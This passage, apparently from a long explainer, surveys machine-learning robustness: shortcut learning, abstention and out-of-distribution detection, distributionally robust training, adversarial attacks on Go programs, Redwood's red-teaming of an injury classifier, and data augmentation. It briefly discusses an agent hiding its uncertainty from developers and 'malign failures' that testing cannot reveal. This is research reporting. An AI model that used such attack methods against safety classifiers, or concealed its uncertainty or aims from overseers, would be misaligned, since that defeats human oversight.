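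A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The gap arose because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one scores 0.861. Within each hospital, where that rule is useless, the network trained on both scored 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital.

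A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sites. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient helped, but so did most other regions of the image. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model does not necessarily rely on the scanner or hospital just because either can be read from its internal activity. Zech and colleagues found better evidence of reliance by drawing 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut raised the score that developers would normally see, while performance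 elsewhere got worse.

This complicates the case for broader data, because adding a second hospital created the shortcut. The pooled network still had the highest score of the three in Indiana, but 39 cases are too few to be sure that it was better. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a paper on a type of medical scanner that uses light and sound, suggests that data from many devices may make any one device less useful as a clue to the diagnosis, provided there are enough samples and the diagnoses are balanced across devices.

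Shortcut learning is still a concern in medicine. In March 2026 the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning* described research suggesting that many networks that predict a tumour's biology from microscope images rely on visual features that are only correlated with it. Fayyaz Minhas, who led the study, compared this to judging a restaurant by the queue outside.

Language models can use grammar in the same way. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned the open OLMo 2 models on 21,606 examples in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern (a fixed order of parts of speech). The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly when they came in the usual pattern, but only 40% when they came in a pattern from another subject. When key words were replaced with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer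 93% of the time. With random words in the usual pattern, that figure fell to 13%, so grammar alone was not enough to produce the answer. The smaller models showed similar gaps between the usual pattern and patterns from other subjects.

Shaib and colleagues deliberately tied grammar to subject in the data, so their result shows what models can learn from such data, not how often this happens. They also tested models they had not fine-tuned. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with some words replaced by synonyms, OLMo 2 7B scored 61% on familiar sentence patterns and 46% on unfamiliar ones. Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model, fell only from 84% to 81%. The researchers did not have full knowledge of the training data, so they used the models' performance to judge which patterns were familiar, and this method would create some gap by itself.

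### Straight lines and constant answers

A network's basic units also affect what it does far from its training data. A common type outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. A network built from these units computes a function made of flat pieces joined at bends. A finite network has finitely many pieces, so if we keep moving away from the data in a fixed direction, we eventually pass the last bend, and the output follows a straight line from there on.

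Suppose such a network has learned *y* = *x*² from values of *x* between −2 and 2, and its last bend is near the edge of that range. The slope there is about 4, so at *x* = 10 the network predicts roughly 4 + 4 × 8 = 36, but the right answer is 100. A classifier's scores for each answer also follow straight lines far from the training data, and the gap between the top two usually keeps growing with distance. With two options, a gap of 1 means 73% confidence, and a gap of 10 means 99.995%. A network can therefore assign almost full confidence to an answer just because the input is far from that data.

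Photographs rarely become strange in this way, because pixels have a maximum brightness. A blurred or rotated photograph has different contents rather than ever larger numbers. For such inputs, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often drift towards a constant. The constant is usually close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input at all:

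*f*\* = the value of *f* that minimises (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*, *y*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ are the *N* training answers and *L* is the loss. For squared error, *f*\* is the average answer. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the proportion of each category in the training data. With ten equally common categories, the classifier drifts towards giving each a probability of 10%.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of everyday objects, animals, faces, skin lesions and Amazon reviews, using three loss functions. They tested the networks on shifted versions, such as sketches instead of photographs, blurred faces and skin images from other countries. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to separate its inputs from the training inputs. The easier the inputs were to separate, the closer the network's predictions generally were to the constant.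 The Amazon result is weaker evidence because they kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network is likely to make less confident predictions on those anyway.

In their explanation, each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. After training, the weights respond strongly to the few combinations of features that matter for the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those combinations less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers until the constants dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to *f*\*. They also proved that the signal can shrink like this in a simplified type of deep network.

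Some shifts did not produce this drift. Images altered on purpose to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions further from the constant, probably because the alterations strengthened the signal. In a network that estimated people's ages from their faces, blur produced the expected drift, but speckled noise made the estimates older. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, predictions do not drift towards the constant when a shift strengthens a shortcut the network relies on. FourCastNet's pressure forecasts for the great storms levelled off near the lowest value in its tropical training data, instead of continuing downwards or returning to the average. Kang and colleagues did not test large chatbots, which may fall back on patterns learned in pretraining instead of a single answer.

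### Making the constant answer a cautious one

If a network's predictions drift towards a known constant, developers can try to choose a loss for which that constant leads to safe behaviour. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action on a ten-category image task. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. Always naming the same category would be right a tenth of the time and earn an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is worse than abstaining. The network abstained more often as the images became stranger.

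The rewards have to suit the data. Suppose a network reads X-rays, 90% of which are healthy. As before, it gets 1 for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one, and it can refer any X-ray to a doctor for 0. Always answering "healthy" then averages 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which beats referring, so a network that drifted to its constant answer would declare the strangest X-rays healthy. If the reward for missing an illness is −20 instead of −4, always answering "healthy" averages 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the network drifts towards referring.

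On four datasets, the reward-predicting network did about as well as a standard classifier on familiar images and increasingly better on shifted ones. The comparison favoured the reward-predicting network, because the standard classifier had been trained only to name categories and never abstained. A stronger baseline would be the same classifier with a rule to abstain when its confidence is low. With these rewards, answering is worthwhile only if the probability *p* of being right satisfies *p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* above 80%. Kang and colleagues did include such a rule as an ideal, but they adjusted the classifier's confidence using the shifted images, which developers can rarely do in advance.

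### Detecting strange inputs

A confidence threshold is the simplest way to decide when to abstain. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give the top answer a probability of 98%, while scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 give it 51%. With a threshold of 80%, the system accepts the first input and rejects the second. This method can fail because a familiar but difficult image can also produce a low probability, and a strange image with one strongly recognised feature can produce a high one.

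A nearest-neighbour detector takes the network's internal representation of a new input, usually from just before the final layer, and measures its distance from the closest training examples. If the distance is too great, the detector rejects the input, even if the classifier is confident.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors, including these two, on 56 networks. The networks all had the same design, ResNet-50, and the same ImageNet training photographs, but different training recipes. The strange images came from eight collections, ranging from close relatives of the trained categories to handwritten digits and simulated sensor failures. The scores below are again AUCs, here the chance that a detector ranks a random image from the first group as more familiar than a random image from the second.

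| Detector | Correctly classified familiar images against strange ones | Misclassified familiar images against strange ones | Correctly classified familiar images against misclassified ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM, which compares patterns of activity in many layers | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Confidence is the best of the three at detecting the network's mistakes on familiar images. GRAM is the most consistent at separating familiar images from strange ones, but it cannot detect mistakes on the familiar ones. A safe system would need to do both, because the harm from a wrong answer does not depend on whether the input was strange or just difficult.

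Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level reached by the standard recipe. Below that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38. Above it, the correlation was −0.08, close to zero, so further gains in accuracy brought no general gain in detection, contrary to what researchers had often assumed.

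Some modern training recipes clearly harmed some detectors. Recipes that blend training images, for example, compress the network's internal representations so that familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Detectors that rely on the network's output were harmed most, while those based on distances or on broader statistics were steadier. The particular pairing of recipe and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in scores, far more than either did alone. A developer who retrains a network to improve its accuracy therefore needs to test the detector again.

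Every strange image in these experiments showed something outside the network's 1,000 categories, so rejecting it was always right. The experiments did not test familiar objects in unusual settings, such as a cow on a beach. The network has the right category for that image, and rejecting every unusual cow would make it much less useful. The study also used mainly one network design, though a preliminary test on a newer type agreed with its main findings.

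### The case for caution

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by Benjamin Plaut of the University of California, Berkeley, sets out a research programme based on detecting unfamiliar situations and acting carefully in them. Plaut thinks more varied training probably helps, but that no training set can cover everything an agent will meet in a changing world. Good generalisation can't fill every gap either. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on surfaces that were always clear, and now there is a vase in the way. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so the robot needs more information. Constant human supervision would provide it, but would be too slow and expensive for large numbers of agents. Plaut proposes that the agent ask for help when it is uncertain, and do something safe while it waits.

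Plaut and colleagues tested this idea in a video game where an agent had learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They let the agent hand control to an expert and measured how well it did for a given number of requests. Asking for help when the agent's highest action probability fell below a threshold worked moderately well. Two more elaborate methods, one based on disagreement between several networks and the other on a boundary drawn around familiar data, did no better than choosing levels at random. These methods may have failed because moving the coin hardly changes the image.

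The best method had the agent ask for help with a fixed probability at every step, whatever the image showed, so an agent that had wandered for longer was more likely to have asked. This worked because running to the wall was harmless. If reaching the wrong goal had killed the agent, help would often have come too late.

Results for language models are more encouraging. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models fine-tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence were not right 80% of the time, and more capable chat models were no better calibrated. But answers given with higher confidence were still more likely to be right, and this link was stronger in more capable models. A confidence threshold can therefore help separate right answers from wrong ones even when the confidence is not an accurate probability.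 However, answering multiple-choice questions is much simpler than acting over many steps, and Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents' confidence did not help predict which customer-service tasks they would fail.

Plaut's group tried a simpler approach with agents, which was to tell them they could quit. The group tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving software tools, and another language model scored the results. Detailed instructions to quit if the agent could not rule out harm, or needed more information, raised safety by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. Plaut notes that no version of the experiment urged care without mentioning quitting, so the gain may come partly from the reminder about safety.

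Plaut also proves that caution can work under certain assumptions. Some assumptions are unavoidable, because if one unknown action leads to permanent success and another to permanent disaster, trial and error cannot make the first choice safe. Plaut and colleagues show that if an agent can ask a mentor for help and transfer knowledge between similar situations, the average gap between its performance and the mentor's can shrink towards zero while it asks less and less often. This result assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, which no practical detector can do.

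A second result replaces the mentor with a safe fallback that always earns zero. It assumes that acting in the most familiar situation earns a positive reward *r*, and that the reward changes by at most *K* for each unit of distance from that situation. Acting at a distance *d* therefore earns at least *r* − *Kd*, which is more than the fallback earns while *d* is below *r*/*K*. The agent can explore outwards gradually, accepting small losses to find out where acting earns a positive reward, and abstain where the possible loss is too large. The assumption fails if a tiny change in the situation can turn a good action into a disaster.

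In practice, the fallback is often the harder requirement. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient. An agent that asks for help needs someone competent to respond in time, and a shift that affects thousands of systems at once would produce thousands of simultaneous requests. Plaut argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but recognises that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway. Plaut also accepts that an agent with aims of its own might hide its uncertainty, and intends caution as part of training rather than as a way to catch an agent already working against its developers.

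Confident mistakes are a problem even for an agent with no such aims, because it asks for help only when it recognises an input as unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The hillside had the feature the network associated with sheep, so the answer could easily have passed a confidence threshold.

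## Training against the worst case

Ordinary training weights every example equally, so a rare group has little influence on what a network learns. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) changes the target. Developers choose a set *Q* of distributions that the network might meet in use, then train it for whichever of them is currently worst:

minimise, over θ, the value of max *L*(θ, *q*), over every *q* in *Q*.

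Here θ is the network's parameters and *L*(θ, *q*) is its expected loss when inputs come from *q*. If *Q* contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary training. If *Q* contains every possible distribution, the maximum is the worst-case error *W*. The useful choices of *Q* are larger than the first set and smaller than the second.

### Raising the weight of the worst group

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, filled *Q* with every mixture of a few known groups. An average cannot exceed its largest component, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Training therefore has to minimise the largest of the group losses. Their algorithm, group DRO, gives each group a weight and repeats four steps:

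1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Measure the network's loss ℓ on the example, and multiply the group's weight by *e*^(ηℓ), where η is a small positive number.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

A group with a high loss gains weight until the network improves on it. The extra steps add less than 5% to the running time.

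Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. A network that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training photographs correctly but gets every waterbird on land wrong. The table shows the group weights over two rounds, starting from 25% each. The losses are invented, and η is 0.5, large enough to show the effect quickly.

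| Group | Training photographs | Weight in ordinary training | Loss | Weight after one round | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% | 0.1 | 16% | 9% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 4% | 1.0 | 25% | 22% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% | 0.3 | 18% | 11% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% | 2.0 | 41% | 59% |

The real experiments also covered hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare, and MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" are a misleading clue. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group a network handles worst. Group DRO raised it by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points:

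| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Changing the training target was not enough on its own. With the usual settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of celebrity photos, and group DRO was less than a point better on the worst group in MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, including the rare ones, so every group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had no high-loss group to prioritise. The networks still did poorly on new examples from the rare groups.

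Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data so closely. They either stopped training early or penalised large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times more heavily than usual. A network under such a penalty cannot fit every example, and the training target determines which ones it gets wrong. On Waterbirds, ordinary training with the heavy penalty correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training photographs and 21.3% of its new ones. Group DRO with the same penalty reached 97.5% and 84.6%.

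### Simpler methods, and the need to know the groups

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with much simpler methods on these three datasets and a collection of online comments. One method discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves 224 of the 4,795 photographs, yet the network trained on them scored 89.1% on its worst group, against 87.1% for group DRO. Averaged over the four datasets, this method scored 78.8% and group DRO 80.5%. Group DRO's lead came mostly from MultiNLI, where it beat every other method by more than 8 points.

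Ordinary training also reached 85.5% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, much higher than in the original comparison. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Much of the apparent benefit of a worst-case target can therefore come from choosing among ordinary networks by worst-group accuracy. When the researchers chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

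Choosing a model by its accuracy on the worst group requires group labels, at least in the held-out data, and somebody has to suspect a shortcut before they can label examples by it. The suspicion does not have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label "male" in the celebrity data with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant labels, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still scored 78.9% on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the "male" label and 37.8% for ordinary training. But no weighting method, including group DRO, can help with a group that has no examples, such as the strong cyclones missing from FourCastNet's training data.

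### Why not guard against everything

Developers who do not know the groups could make *Q* very large, but the hardest inputs would then determine the worst-case loss. Suppose a dataset of cats and dogs contains a picture too blurred to identify, which appears twice, once with each label. With the usual loss, no network can do better on that pair than to give each answer 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A network that answers 50% for every picture also has a worst-case loss of 0.69, so by this standard it is as good as a network that classifies all the other pictures correctly.

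Real methods are less extreme, but they have the same weakness. Holland and Hamada (2024), in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration*, point out that emphasising rare, difficult examples usually means neglecting most of the data, which harms performance on new inputs. They examined SharpDRO, a method for classifying corrupted images that requires information about how badly each training image is corrupted. It had produced excellent results with large networks, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they used a much smaller one. A large network can fit easy and hard images alike, so emphasising the hard ones does it little harm. Holland and Hamada did better with small networks by also penalising losses far above or below a chosen level.

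Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a compromise for data from many domains, such as different hospitals or cameras. They treat the domains themselves as random draws from a larger population of domains. A network's risk, meaning its expected loss, varies from one domain to another, and training minimises a high quantile of that risk:

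minimise *t*, subject to: the probability that a random domain's risk is at most *t* is at least α.

With α = 0.5 the target is performance in a typical domain, and with α = 1 it is performance in the worst domain. With α = 0.9, the network's risk should stay at or below *t* in nine domains out of ten. Developers have a limited number of training domains, so Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the observed risks. The curve's upper tail extends beyond the largest observed risk, which allows for test domains worse than any in training.

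In ColoredMNIST, colour gives the wrong answer for 10% of digits in one training domain and 20% in the other, while shape is wrong for 25% in both. Group DRO selects colour because its worst training error, 20%, is lower than shape's 25%. In the test domain, however, colour is wrong 90% of the time. A normal distribution fitted to colour's two training error rates has a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of about 7%. Its α-quantile passes 25% once α exceeds about 0.92, which makes shape the better choice by that measure. In the experiment, after some initial ordinary training, group DRO scored 29% in the test domain. The quantile method scored 71.4%, about as well as a network trained on grey digits. The method succeeds here because it penalises variation between domains, although two domains provide very little evidence about the shape of a distribution's tail.

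Eastwood and colleagues also used photographs from wildlife cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. With α = 0.9, the risk at the 90th percentile of test cameras was 1.81, against 2.73 for ordinary training, and the average risk was 0.98, against 1.31. Group DRO's average risk was 1.73, higher than that of ordinary training, and even its risk on the worst camera was slightly higher. But the highest quantiles are estimated from only one or two of the 48 cameras. On five standard image collections with four to six domains each, the quantile method's average accuracy was 64.1%, less than one percentage point above ordinary training.

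The guarantee of success with probability α holds only if the training domains and the domains in use are drawn independently from the same population. Eastwood and colleagues concede that this is rarely true, since hospitals share suppliers and funders. They suggest collecting data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals before deploying a system nationwide. That sample would support a guarantee for 90% of hospitals much better than one for 99%, which would depend on about one hospital in the sample. Neither guarantee would cover kinds of hospital that did not exist when the sample was taken.

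### Searching for inputs that fail

All these methods reweight data that developers already have. Adversarial training adds examples on which the current network fails. Its usual form for images is

minimise, over θ, the average over training examples of [max ℓ(θ; *x* + δ, *y*), over every δ in Δ],

where *x* is an image, *y* its right answer and Δ the set of allowed changes, for example any change of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 to each pixel. The inner search starts from a training image, shifts its pixels in the direction that raises the loss most steeply, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. After several such steps, the outer update adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image, with its original label. If the search takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations as usual. Data augmentation is much cheaper because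 it applies fixed transformations without searching for failures. For agents, some methods search instead for whole environments in which the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve.

The set Δ limits what the network can learn from this process. If Δ is too wide, it includes changes that alter the right answer, such as a stroke that turns a 3 into an 8. But a network trained with a narrow Δ learns nothing about other kinds of novelty, such as an overturned lorry on an empty road, which changing pixels by 8 brightness levels can't produce.

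Training a network to withstand small changes to images can also lower its accuracy on unaltered ones. Suppose one bold feature of an image gives the right answer 90% of the time. Another 1,000 faint features are each right only 53% of the time, but their sum is right 99% of the time. Shifting every faint feature by about 15% of its normal variation makes their sum wrong 99% of the time. A network trained against such shifts has to rely on the bold feature, so its accuracy on unaltered images falls from 99% to 90%.

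### Go programs that kept losing

The board game Go should be a favourable case for adversarial training. An opponent can only place stones or pass, the best programs far surpass humans, and a program loses nothing in principle by becoming harder to beat. These programs also learn by playing against themselves, so they already face an opponent of equal strength.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second network, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters. The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early. When the researchers blocked this with a rule about passing, another adversary learned a better trick, which was to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones,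 then surround and capture the ring. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computing KataGo had used. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but human experts have learned to use its trick.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on positions from the attack, and later versions easily beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against these versions. One won 65% of games against the version from December 2023, which searched 4,096 positions a move. Another, which led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, won 91% when KataGo searched 512, still a superhuman setting. The developer added positions from both attacks to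 the training data, but a further adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of games against the version from May 2024 at 65,536 positions a move.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But the last round's adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defender, won 81% when KataGo searched 512 positions a move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The defence made attacks harder but did not stop them. KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general danger, although the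 different rings look much alike to a human and are about equally easy for one to handle.

One possible cause of KataGo's weakness to the ring attack was its convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board and might evaluate large rings badly. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but it still lost 78% of games to a version of the attack. They think self-play training is a more likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions.

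Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got better results by combining the two designs. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, their measure of how often the attack would succeed fell from 70% to 24%. But the recorded games are a fixed attack, which Tseng and colleagues found easy to defend against. A new adversary trained against the combined network would be a harder test. KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo now plays more strongly and misreads complicated fights less often. That is an improvement in average strength, which had not protected earlier versions from attack.

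These adversaries were trained against their target over a very large number of games, and most systems will never face an opponent like that. The results are still relevant to ordinary distribution shift, because the weakness existed before anyone looked for it and extensive training on nearby examples did not remove it.

### A filter for violent stories

Redwood Research, the group whose 99.997% reliability Vance quoted, tried to make a language system that almost never fails. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the attempt. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers used a missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

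The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets and then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier accepted. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, paraphrased these into thousands more. Contractors also used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. After each round of attacks, the researchers added the successful ones to the training data and trained a new classifier.

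The average time to find a failure about doubled between the first classifier and the final one, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The failures the contractors found also became milder. The first classifier had accepted an exchange in which a character turns out to have lost a hand, while the worst of ten examples against the final one only implied that someone's father had died. However, the researchers could still find blatant injuries that the final classifier accepted by using methods the contractors had not tried, so the milder examples reflected the contractors' limits as well as the classifier's progress.

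Of 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the first and final classifiers each missed two of them. Adversarial training did not visibly harm ordinary performance, but the test was far too small to show whether it had helped. Most of the reliability came from an extremely cautious threshold. The classifier rejected any snippet it scored above about 0.2% for injury, including roughly a quarter of harmless ones. This hardly affected the quality of the stories because the language model could generate replacements, but a system that controls a car has no such supply of harmless alternatives.

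### What a search can miss

Christiano, who originally proposed the Redwood project, described the basic limit of adversarial training in 2018. However long developers search for failures, others will probably turn up in the wider world. Suppose finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds. The 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, but a system used by millions of people could run into the 30th quite soon. He suggested making the search easier, for example by altering the network's internal activity directly instead of constructing an input that produces it. Tseng and colleagues recommend similar methods for Go, where finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

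Christiano also proposed two supplements. One is verification, which means proving mathematically that no input in a given set makes the network behave unacceptably. Such proofs are very hard for large networks, and somebody has to define "unacceptably" precisely. A slow but trusted model could serve as the definition, and the proof would then show that a faster network never departs badly from it.

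Transparency means examining a network's internal workings for signs of how it might fail. Christiano imagined aliens who train captured humans to solve mathematics problems. The humans always comply, but only because they expect to die otherwise. Testing their behaviour would not reveal this motive, but looking inside their heads might. He was most hopeful about detecting malign failures, in which a system competently pursues the wrong aim. Training makes a part of the network competent only if that part does something on the training data, so inspectors could look for its activity on that data. He also warned against repeatedly training away whatever the inspectors find, because the failures that survive might be ones they cannot understand.

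Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this work would remove some failures, but he saw no strong argument that it would remove them all. An adversary would have to find every way the system could fail, and inspectors would need to know that their tools revealed every failure in a form they could understand. Using a trusted model as the definition seemed possible in theory, but a proof might need to consult it far more often than training does. Christiano answered that checking an easy property of a network trained for a hard task might take little extra computation. Shah agreed that computation was not a clear obstacle, but he still doubted that these methods would find every failure.

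## Data augmentation

Data augmentation, unlike adversarial training, alters training examples at random, using changes that developers choose in advance. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a crop, a small rotation or a change of brightness, so developers can add altered copies to the training data without paying anyone to label them.

### Averaging over changes that should not matter

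Let *G* be a set of transformations that leave the right answer unchanged. Training with augmentation means

minimise, over θ, (1/*n*) Σ [average of ℓ(θ; *g*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), over *g* drawn at random from *G*],

where the sum runs over the *n* training examples. The formula for adversarial training has a maximum where this one has an average. The training program draws one transformation for each example at each step. As Chen, Dobriban and Lee show in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019), the resulting parameter changes match those from the full average, apart from random noise.

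Data augmentation in effect trains the network on a wider distribution. Suppose all the training photographs are sharp, but half of the photographs the network processes in use have a certain kind of blur. The ratio *M*, which limits how much the loss can grow under shift, is then infinite. If developers apply the same blur to a tenth of the training photographs, *M* falls to 5 (0.5 divided by 0.1), and a low training loss again limits the loss in use, though this guarantee does not extend to other kinds of blur.

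Chen and colleagues prove that when the transformations leave the distribution of images and answers unchanged, augmentation makes the trained model depend less on which examples were in the training set. If the distribution is only approximately unchanged, averaging over the transformations also introduces a bias, and augmentation can do more harm than good.

Augmentation can make training labels wrong if the transformation changes what an image shows. Suppose half the images in a training set are 6s and half are 9s, and each is turned upside down with a probability of one half but keeps its original label. If an upside-down 6 looks exactly like a 9, an image that looks like a 6 is equally likely to have either label. The best a network can do is give each label a probability of 50%, even for upright 6s, however many examples it trains on. Real handwriting leaves some clues, and in *Self-supervised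 Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019), a simple linear classifier got 13% of rotated 6s and 9s wrong.

Developers have to check one dataset at a time whether a transformation can change an example's category. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) removed rotation from a standard list of transformations before training on one set of digits. It also removed sideways shifts, because an 8 pushed halfway out of the picture can look like a 3. Such changes of category are fairly rare for photographs of objects. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) reports that transformations almost never turn a plane into a car, but often make it unrecognisable. *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees* (2026) notes that statistical tests can check whether the data support an invariance, though someone has to propose it first.

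### AugMix and mixup

The standard test of augmentation for images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. These corruptions raised the error of typical networks of the time from 22% to 64%. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Researchers normally keep the test corruptions out of training so that they can measure robustness to changes that were not in the training data.

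Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed a method that alters each training image in four steps:

1. Build three chains, each consisting of one to three operations picked at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colours. The strength of an operation is often random too.
2. Apply each chain to the original image, then average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights.
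3. Average the outcome with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the process to get a second altered version, then train on the original and both versions together.

The loss in the last step is

ℓ(*p*, *y*) + λ JS(*p*; *p*₁; *p*₂),

where *p*, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities the network gives for the original and the two altered versions, and λ sets the strength of the second term. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the three disagree. If *m* is their average,

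JS = ⅓ [KL(*p*‖*m*) + KL(*p*₁‖*m*) + KL(*p*₂‖*m*)], with KL(*p*‖*m*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*), summed over the categories.

Suppose there are two categories, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% for the original and one altered version, but 30% for the other altered version. The penalty is 0.19, but it would be zero if the network gave 90% for all three. The label *y* applies only to the original, and the altered versions just have to produce the same answer.

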